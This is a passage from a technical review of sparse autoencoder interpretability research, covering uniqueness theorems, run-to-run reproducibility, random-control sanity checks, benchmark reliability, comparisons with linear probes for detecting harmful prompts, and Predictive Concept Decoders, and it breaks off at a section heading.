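Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different entries for the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which any encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different entries. Their construction adds two slanted directions to a plane that already has two entries. For example, suppose the existing entries are red and square, and the new ones lie along $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. The activation $(1, 1)$ then equals red plus square, each with a coefficient of 1, and it also equals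 the sum of the two slanted entries, each with a coefficient of about 0.75. Both codes have two active entries and no error, so an auditor could read "red" and "square" from one SAE and neither from the other. Specialists in sparse coding already knew that such dictionaries exist, and the theorem doesn't show that training usually finds them.

The remedy is a condition on how entries combine. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if, for every code $z$ with at most $k$ active entries,

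$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The weighted sum of a few entries must be about as long as its list of coefficients, to within a tolerance $\delta$. This holds when any few entries are nearly at right angles to one another. Red and square satisfy it with $\delta = 0$. Red and "red square" need a $\delta$ of at least 0.71, because with a coefficient of 1 each, the list of coefficients has a squared length of 2 and the weighted sum has a squared length of 3.41.

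Nobody can check this for every combination, since there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 entries out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that covers only combinations the data produce. For two inputs drawn at random, any mixture of the entries active on at least one of them must preserve length to within $\delta$.

They prove that two SAEs with this property have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to the order and sign of the entries. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also assumes that the codes are varied enough. For instance, each entry must be the only one shared by some pair of inputs. An entry for "labrador" that was active only when the entry for "dog" was active would break this assumption. The guarantee applies to the training distribution, and it doesn't establish that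 the SAEs' entries match the concepts the model uses.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began formalising its proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their assumption about varied coefficients was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one, which they expect to fail only in pathological cases.

The experiments compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three modified versions. The first modification allows negative coefficients, so one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty for violating the approximate property. The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its answer in five steps. On artificial data with independent random directions, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly stable, with pairs of training runs agreeing on 99.7% of active entries,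 compared with 11% for TopK. But these data included negative coefficients, which put TopK at a disadvantage.

The results on real activations were much less clear. In the table, similarity is the average cosine similarity of paired entries from two training runs. Overlap is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either. DINOv2 is a vision model.

| Version | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Similarity, DINOv2 | Overlap, DINOv2 |
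|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Negative coefficients | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| ... and penalty | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| ... and five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

With 40 active entries per run, an overlap of 0.40 means the two runs share about 23 entries, and 0.63 means they share about 31. So two dictionaries with a similarity of 0.81, which sounds high, can produce codes that differ in almost half of their active entries.

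On the language model, allowing negative coefficients helped most, while the penalty the theory recommends made the encoder's codes less stable. The same penalty helped a separate search algorithm that computed codes from the same dictionary, so it seems to improve the dictionary in a way that doesn't benefit the encoder. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the lowest stability. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only guarantees agreement as the error approaches zero, and the squared error on Pythia-160M was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations of length 1.

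Stability also made little difference to one common measure of usefulness, how accurately a few entries can identify concepts chosen in advance. All four versions scored between 90.6% and 90.9%.

### How much changes from one training run to the next

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched the entries of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a pair as shared if both matchings produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Of 32,768 entries, 42% were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

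Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the dictionary entries in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap between SAEs grew with longer training but fell when the dictionary was larger or more entries were active.

Many entries found in only one run seem to be meaningful rather than accidents of training. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe the entries, then tested how well each description picked out the texts on which the entry was active. Descriptions of shared entries scored higher on average, but those of many unshared entries also scored well. One unshared entry was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to something different. These scores have problems,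 however, which tests against random controls reveal. If an auditor finds no entry for a concept such as deception, that is weak evidence that the model has no such feature, because another run might have produced one.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that good design choices can make features consistent. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations. This only partly conflicts with the 30% and 42%, because the average can be high even when many entries differ. For example, if 60% of the entries matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, although 40% of the entries would be different. The two groups also trained different SAEs, and smaller dictionaries agree more.

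The two studies do disagree about which sparsity rule is more reproducible. Song and colleagues found that TopK was far more consistent than the older penalty on artificial data. But Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, SAEs with the older penalty shared more entries than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of SAEs with the older penalty found that over 90% of entries were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries. Real activations are a better guide for an auditor than artificial data, so the artificial result is not a good reason to expect TopK to be more reproducible in practice.

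### Why an optimal dictionary hides hierarchies

Two runs can also learn the same wrong features. In the example with red and square objects, the training objective would favor learning "red square" in every run with three entries and no constant $b$.

Most theorems about recovering a true dictionary assume that sparse, separate factors generated the data. Dorrell drops this assumption and asks what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. He studies the version with a penalty on the coefficients. For two entries, his condition compares the angle $\theta$ between their directions with the behaviour of entry 2 while entry 1 is inactive:

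$$-\cos\theta \;\text{ lies within the range of }\; \frac{z_2 - \bar{z}_2}{\bar{z}_2 - \min z_2} \;\text{ over inputs where } z_1 = 0$$

Here $\bar{z}_2$ is the average coefficient of entry 2. Let entry 1 be "dog" and entry 2 be "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so the coefficient of "labrador" is zero, its minimum. The fraction is then always $-1$, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1, which means the two entries point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate entries for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is.

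A sparse dictionary can avoid activating both a "dog" entry and a "labrador" entry for the same input in two ways. It can replace "dog" with an entry for each breed, which researchers call feature splitting. Or the "labrador" entry can also encode the information about dogs, so that the "dog" entry stays inactive on labradors, which is called feature absorption. Absorption explains why an entry for words starting with S may fail to respond to "short", and an auditor who trusted the entry's name would miss such cases.

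Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 frequently active entries, which form about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia, or to computer code. On French text, for example, an entry for French loan words was active so often that it was always active when a certain grammatical entry was. Checking for violations takes little compute and can warn auditors that a dictionary no longer fits the text they are examining. But finding no violations on familiar text doesn't show that GPT-2 lacks hierarchies, because the SAE's training objective removes them from the dictionary even if the model has them.

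Another option is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each entry of a larger one and run it only when its parent entry is active. On Gemma 2-2B, a small language model from Google, one parent entry responded to marriage in general, and its sub-entries included divorce and engagement. Reconstruction also improved. However, this design produces parents and children because they are built into it, just as a flat list is built into an ordinary SAE.

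### SAE dictionaries compared with labelled concepts

Concept bottleneck models give researchers something to compare an SAE with. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that both methods learn directions and combine them with coefficients that are not negative. Everything that a dictionary with entries $d_1, \dots, d_K$ can build in this way forms a cone:

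$$C_D = \Big\{ \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

If an SAE has found the concepts that people care about, a bottleneck model's concept directions should lie in or near the SAE's cone, and a few entries should be enough to rebuild each one. Rocchi and colleagues define coverage as the share that the SAE can rebuild. They also use $R^2$, the share of variation explained, to measure how well the SAE's coefficients predict the bottleneck model's concept scores.

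They tried this on three vision models and included untrained SAEs with random directions. On ImageNet with ResNet50, coverage was 0.17 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the random one. Random directions point everywhere, so their cone contains something close to almost any concept. High coverage is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has learned concepts. Prediction was a better test, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for the trained SAE and 0.32 for the random one. But on bird photographs the gap was small (0.96 against 0.85), because a linear prediction can combine many entries, none of which has to match a concept by itself.

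A stricter measure compares the 20 most active SAE entries with the 20 most active labelled concepts in the same picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained SAEs scored between 0.09 and 0.17, and random ones scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Training brings the entries closer to human concepts, but most still don't match.

These results also depend on the SAE's design. When Rocchi and colleagues allowed more active entries, the SAE recovered more of the labelled concepts, but individual entries matched them less closely. A dictionary about twice as large as the activation space gave the best balance between the two. The researchers stress that the labelled concepts are only a partial reference. The main comparison used jointly trained bottleneck models, which are prone to leakage, so some of the variation that an SAE has to predict may not belong to the named concepts.

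### Which assumptions real language models meet

One assumption of the uniqueness theorems is a fixed limit on the number of active entries. TopK SAEs always meet it, but only because they are built to enforce such a limit. Evidence is mixed on whether a language model's activations are sums of a few directions.

Some features are not sparse. Dorrell discusses Sun and colleagues' finding that SAEs on Gemma 2 learn entries active on 10% to 50% of inputs, often in pairs that point in opposite directions. According to his theory, the most efficient way to represent a single quantity that is present more than half the time is to split it into a positive and a negative entry, so the two entries would be halves of one feature.

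Other features may not be single directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Structuring Sparsity* that networks represent some concepts as curves or regions, and that the position within a curve or region also carries meaning. They built artificial activations by adding up points from known circles, spheres and similar shapes. A TopK SAE broke each shape into fragments, and its best-matching entry explained on average about 53% of the variation in a shape's contribution. Methods that switch whole groups of directions on and off explained 93% to 97%. The tests on real activations used vision models, so these tests don't show how common such shapes are in language models.

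Nelson and colleagues measured how well the dictionaries for Pythia-160M preserve length. With their penalty, the squared length of a combination typically changed by about 34%, compared with 43% for an ordinary TopK SAE. The tolerance $\delta$ in the theorem has to cover the worst case, so it must be larger than these typical values. The classical theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which none of the SAEs they trained achieved. Song and colleagues could set the right number of dictionary entries in their artificial data, but nobody knows the right number for a language model. Researchers can't find it by enlarging the dictionary until the results stabilize, because larger dictionaries agreed less in the tests by Paulo and Belrose.

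## Sparse autoencoder features tested against random controls and known answers

In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, many entries that appeared in only one training run still had descriptions that predicted well where those entries were active. That is reassuring only if an SAE that had learned nothing would do worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs first on artificial activations whose true features they knew, and then on real activations with part of each SAE fixed at random values.

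### Artificial activations with 3,200 known features

Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 active features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. This is a much harder problem than recovering the 16 directions that Song and colleagues used. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of entries and the correct target for how many should be active. They compared TopK with three other designs: BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of each input; JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each entry; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

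They measured reconstruction by explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The value is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average. To measure recovery, they took each true feature and found its highest cosine similarity with any dictionary entry.

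When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK entry with a similarity above 0.8.

In a second version, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Under the researchers' frequency formula, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the features. But an auditor may care most about a rare feature, such as one for a trigger phrase.

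Like Song and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active entries. Their artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true features, with an average similarity of 0.64 when 20 entries were active, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### Dictionaries with random parts

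Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so the second test asks how well an SAE scores when it can't learn properly. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- The frozen decoder gives every entry a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate each entry.
- The frozen encoder computes each entry's score from a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
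- The soft-frozen decoder lets each entry's direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

They compared these on three common measures besides reconstruction. The first is the automated interpretability score, which tests a language model's descriptions of entries much as Paulo and Belrose did. A second model uses each description to predict which of 100 texts activate the entry, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. Half of the texts activate the entry, so guessing would average 0.5. Across 200 randomly chosen entries per SAE, the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the best baseline averaged 0.87.

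Sparse probing tests whether a single entry can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. For each concept, the researchers pick the entry whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and train a classifier on that entry alone. The trained SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.69, where guessing would score 0.5.

The third measure, causal editing, comes from the RAVEL test. The researchers take the activation for "Paris" in a sentence about its country and replace some of its SAE coefficients with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended change succeeds and how often other facts stay the same. The trained SAE scored 0.72 and the best baseline scored 0.73.

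These figures compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline was best on all of them. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK with about 160 active entries.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
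| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which does best on causal editing, is also much less random than it sounds. If $r$ is an entry's starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, training can move the entry to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This has a similarity of 0.6 with $u$. In the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen entry has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a randomly oriented feature. That is correct, but the entry can still move a long way towards such a feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a learned part of about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only to 0.68, which is harder to explain by learned directions.

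A frozen decoder is a cleaner control for directions, and it did much worse on causal editing. By the definition of the score, an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5, since it fails completely at one half of the task and succeeds completely at the other. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect, while 0.72 is not. But the encoder trained with the frozen decoder learns freely, so its entries can still be active on sensible groups of texts, and both the interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when entries are active.

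The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong even by the study's own figures. The study made 30 comparisons between trained and frozen versions across three layers in two language models. Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, too few for the remaining comparisons to establish that the two are equal. The causal editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence either way, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there.

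The baselines show that a high interpretability score isn't enough to verify an SAE's features. An auditor couldn't tell from an average score of 0.87 whether the SAE's directions had been trained or held fixed.

The average interpretability score can also hide bad entries. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the extreme example of a huge dictionary in which nearly all the entries each respond to one particular pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable entries does all the reconstruction. The average score would be excellent. The team therefore recommends weighting each entry's score by how often the entry is active.

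### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that a model looks up for each token) and randomised the rest. A third version was the model before training. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations of each version.

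They used a slightly different interpretability score. A language model read passages with some tokens marked and judged, from an entry's description, whether the marked tokens activate that entry. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for small models.

Heap and colleagues also included a control that should score poorly. They gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token occurred, even when the token was repeated. This version scored close to chance, which suggests that the interpretability score does measure some property of the model, and that the random transformers have this property.

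They probably have information about which word the model is reading. A random transformer still receives the same embedding whenever "whale" occurs, and random weights scramble this information without removing it. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple model. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are active, but they have new directions. An SAE can find them, and the description "active on the word whale" would be correct. The researchers also found some evidence that random networks make their activations sparser than their inputs, but they don't determine which effect matters more.

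The descriptions can therefore be true even though a random transformer gets a similar score, but a good description is no evidence that the model learned the feature in training or that the feature is part of any interesting computation. SAEs also find different things in trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models, entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, they stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

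Language may also be an unusually easy case for a random network, because individual words are rare and already have meanings. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, isn't present in any single input token.

### How reliable the benchmark suite is

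Researchers usually compare SAEs using SAEBench, a suite of tests that includes versions of all three measures above. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench metrics with three checks.

The first check was to run each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in the score is noise. The second used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and tested whether a metric ranks these SAEs by how closely their entries match the known features. The third was to score SAEs throughout training to see whether scores improve and whether a metric distinguishes between different SAEs.

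Two metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, failed badly. For the first, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man, so its predictions of profession depend on gender. They then switch off the $N$ entries most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For the second, they train a separate classifier for each profession and switch off the $N$ entries that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the damage to the others.

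With $N$ at 500, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. On the artificial data with $N$ at 10, Targeted Probe Perturbation had essentially no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Spurious Correlation Removal had a correlation of 0.65 with $N$ at 10 but −0.64 with $N$ at 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even with $N$ at 10, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower on this metric than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. He recommends against using either metric.

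The other metrics are less noisy, but some are still too imprecise for the comparisons researchers make. The table shows average scores for one SAE on Gemma 2-2B, and how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one entry, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
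| Sparse probing, one entry, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five entries, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used sparse probing with five kinds of concept and found a gap of 0.03 between their best random baseline and the trained SAE, which is within the noise of a single run. They averaged three runs, which helps a little, but a metric this coarse could easily miss a real difference.

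Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Chanin could confidently distinguish the variants with only seven of 34 metrics, and four of those seven measure reconstruction, which is weak evidence of recovery. On several of the other metrics, including one-entry sparse probing on five datasets, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Sparse probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable measure of concepts, but it also had trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because both need real language.

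### Weak metrics and unreal features

These results could mean that the metrics are weak, because an SAE can score well without having learned the model's features, or that the features are not real, because nothing in the model corresponds to them. The first conclusion does not imply the second, since an SAE that has learned the model's features can also score well on a weak metric.

The random baselines support only the first conclusion, and the researchers who built them largely agree. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves. Heap and colleagues say their result doesn't imply that SAEs on real models fail to find meaningful features. Smith and colleagues are pessimistic about SAEs in general, but say there is qualitative evidence of far more structure than chance would produce.

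Some of the measurements support this reply too. On Chanin's artificial data, sparse probing scores correlated with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones, at between 0.48 and 0.87, counting only features that the SAE had room to learn. Scores therefore tend to be higher for SAEs that have learned the true features better, though a high score doesn't prove that an SAE has learned them. Scores also get close to the maximum before the features are learned well. When the classifier could use 16 entries, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, while their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

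The second conclusion needs evidence about the features themselves. The strongest such evidence is sparse autoencoders' failure to recover known features from artificial data, which shows that three popular designs can return thousands of wrong directions even when sparse linear features exist and the settings are right. It is unclear whether this happens in language models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that TopK's advantage doesn't carry over to real activations, since frozen versions of TopK also scored well there, but this inference relies on the same metrics they had just shown to be weak.

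Another possible defence is that entries carry meaning in small groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the sparse probing classifier use five entries. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80. They consider this gap modest, but it is larger and more precisely measured than the gap with one entry, so it gives the defence some support. It is little help to auditors, though, because they name and switch off individual entries. If only groups have meanings, the name of a single entry could be wrong even when the dictionary as a whole is useful.

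### A random control for each feature

Average scores can't show which features are real. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) tests features individually in a small network that forecasts implied volatility, or how much traders expect a price to fluctuate, as inferred from option prices. The data covered 45 trading sessions for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Finance already has names for the relevant quantities, so the researchers could specify the concepts in advance.

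A standard analysis of the SAE looked successful. The SAE had entries for five families of concepts that reappeared across training runs, including interest rates, the price of the fund, and moneyness (how far an option's agreed price is from the current one). Probes on its coefficients also predicted four quantities other than moneyness, explaining 27% to 49% of the variation in new data.

The researchers then changed one entry at a time and measured how far the forecast moved. Any change to a network is likely to move its output somewhat, so they compared each effect with that of changing randomly chosen entries. Entries for moneyness had 4.49 times the effect of the random ones. Every other family had an average effect no larger than its random baseline.

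The SAE therefore encoded several quantities without any evidence from this test that the network uses them. A conventional analysis would have reported a nonzero effect for all five families without showing that four of the effects were unremarkable. The network may still use those four, since a quantity could be spread over many entries, each with a small effect, or matter only in combination with others. Changing moneyness and recent skew (how volatility varies across options) together had a larger interaction than changing random pairs of entries ($p = 0.03$), which is some evidence of a combined effect, though weaker than the evidence for moneyness alone. The network is tiny compared with a language model, but the control is simple and would work on any SAE.

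### SAE features against plain linear probes

Even a real feature may not be worth finding if a simpler method works better. For the practical task of detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot, Smith and colleagues compared SAE features from Gemma 2 9B with a linear probe on all the model's activations at one layer.

They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar data, because a linear probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training examples, while a classifier restricted to a few concepts should have to rely on the important ones. So they trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on different datasets with new jailbreaks, phrases that people add to a prompt to get round a model's refusals. They also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

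The linear probe had a probability of over 0.999 of scoring a harmful prompt above a harmless one, even on the unfamiliar data. No single SAE entry fit even the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 entries fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

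Part of the problem is that the SAE discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar data, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data. The team also lists other possible causes. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would capture it poorly. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so that restricting a classifier to a few entries doesn't favour the signal.

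*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result on a wider range of tasks. SAE classifiers sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results, even in difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they repeatedly found promising SAE results that disappeared when compared with a strong baseline. The DeepMind team cited this work and its own results when it deprioritised SAE research.

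The team also defends a narrower use for SAEs. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, so an auditor must already know what to look for. An SAE can reveal things that nobody thought of. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best entries for separating harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found in the data that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar patterns, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such patterns with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts on which a linear probe is most active. But they too say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

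### Readable features that don't steer

A feature with a good name may still give no control over the model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured both properties for all 65,536 features of an SAE on CLIP's image encoder. This encoder supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures.

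To measure readability, an automatic tool compared the images that activate an entry with a list of 1,197 concepts, named the entry after the best match, and scored it by the strength of that match. To measure steering, the researchers showed LLaVA a blank white image, forced one entry to a high value, and asked LLaVA to say in one word what the picture showed. The score was the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's answer and the entry's name.

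| | Steers poorly | Steers well |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to read** | 36% | 25% |
| **Easy to read** | 20% | 19% |

About 39% of the entries were above this SAE's average for readability, 44% for steering, and 19% for both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% would be above average on both, so knowing that an entry has a readable name barely helps predict whether it will steer the model. Because entries are compared only with this SAE's averages, the table can't show how many are useful in absolute terms.

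The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It had entries for 96% of the 1,197 concepts, but for only 55% and 73% of those in two larger lists related to ImageNet, the SAE's training dataset. These figures may overstate the gap, because each entry gets only one name, so a concept can count as missing when its entry is named after a near-synonym.

Kulkarni and colleagues' remedy, CB-SAE, combines an SAE with a concept bottleneck. They delete the entries with the lowest combined scores and add new variables for concepts the user chooses. They train the new variables to restore the reconstruction quality lost by the deletion, match the chosen concepts, and steer reliably. Across several models that describe or generate images, readability improved by an average of 32.1% and steering by 14.5%.

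Some of this gain is automatic, because deleting the worst entries raises the average of those that remain. The new variables are also open to leakage, like those in other concept bottlenecks. Steering on a blank image tests whether an entry can push the model towards a word, but not whether the model relies on that entry when processing an ordinary photograph, which an auditor would need to know.

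## Predictive Concept Decoders, which answer questions from a short list of concepts

An SAE learns its entries by rebuilding activations, and its training doesn't test whether an entry helps anyone predict what the model will do. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different training goal. It trains an encoder to compress a model's activations into a sparse list of concepts, and a separate decoder to answer questions about the model from that list alone. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the work in December 2025, and it later appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

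### One question from activations to answer

The model under study is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. At each token, the encoder takes the activation $a$ from layer 15 and computes

$$a' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the constants $b$ give one score for each of 32,768 dictionary entries, and TopK keeps the 16 highest. $W_{\mathrm{emb}}$ then adds up one learned direction for each of those 16 entries, weighted by its score. An SAE uses almost the same formula but is trained to make $a'$ resemble $a$, whereas here $a'$ only has to be useful to the decoder. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, and it takes in each $a'$ as if it were the embedding of a word.

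In one example, a system message (background text that Llama receives before the conversation) states that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions". The user then asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The encoder reads Llama's activations only at the user's message, which doesn't mention gender, and passes on 16 entries per token. One entry has the label "the token 'Jeff'" in names and places, and another is for the name "Luis". The decoder receives the vectors $a'$, followed by a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender. The right answer is "male". The decoder doesn't receive the message, the original activations or the labels, which a separate automatic procedure writes after training. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select entries to suit the question.

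The list is short for each token, but the total grows with the length of the message. The question about hormones has about ten tokens, so up to 160 entries could be active, and a person has to decide which are relevant to the answer.

### A list trained to predict

In the first training stage, Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of three segments, each 16 tokens long. Llama reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. If $s_t$ is token $t$ of the third segment and $E(a)$ is the encoder's output, training minimises

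$$-\sum_t \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\, E(a)\big)$$

The encoder and decoder are trained together, and a concept on the list is useful only if it helps to predict what comes next. An SAE's training instead penalises any loss of detail from the activation, whether or not that detail affects the output.

However, the text that comes next is what a person wrote, not Llama's continuation. (The researchers also trained the decoder to match Llama's predictions, with similar but slightly worse results.) This stage therefore rewards information about the text as much as information about the model. The decoder doesn't see the second segment, so one of the most helpful things the encoder can send is what that segment contained. The encoder has enough capacity to do this, because choosing 16 entries out of 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, even before counting their strengths,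 while 17 bits are enough to specify any token in Llama's vocabulary.

In the second stage, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user. The question-answering examples come from SynthSys, a dataset covering 80 attributes such as employment and marital status. SynthSys includes only dialogues in which Llama's answers to several questions consistently fitted the attribute. The researchers train on 78 attributes and hold out gender and age for testing. Half of the training examples in this stage are web text, so that the decoder forgets less of what it learned earlier.

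Many entries stop being used during the first stage. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third never reached the top 16 for any token by the end. To prevent this, the researchers track entries that have not been active within the last million tokens. For each activation they pick the 500 such entries that come closest to responding, a set $I$, and add the term

$$-\frac{0.0001}{500} \sum_{i \in I} W_{\mathrm{enc},i} \cdot a$$

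Minimising this term pushes each of the 500 directions slightly towards the activation, so that its dictionary entry is more likely to respond to similar text later. The term kept over 90% of the dictionary in use. Rescaling all directions to the same length didn't solve the problem, and neither did starting with more active entries and gradually reducing their number.

### More training data helps until the labels stop improving

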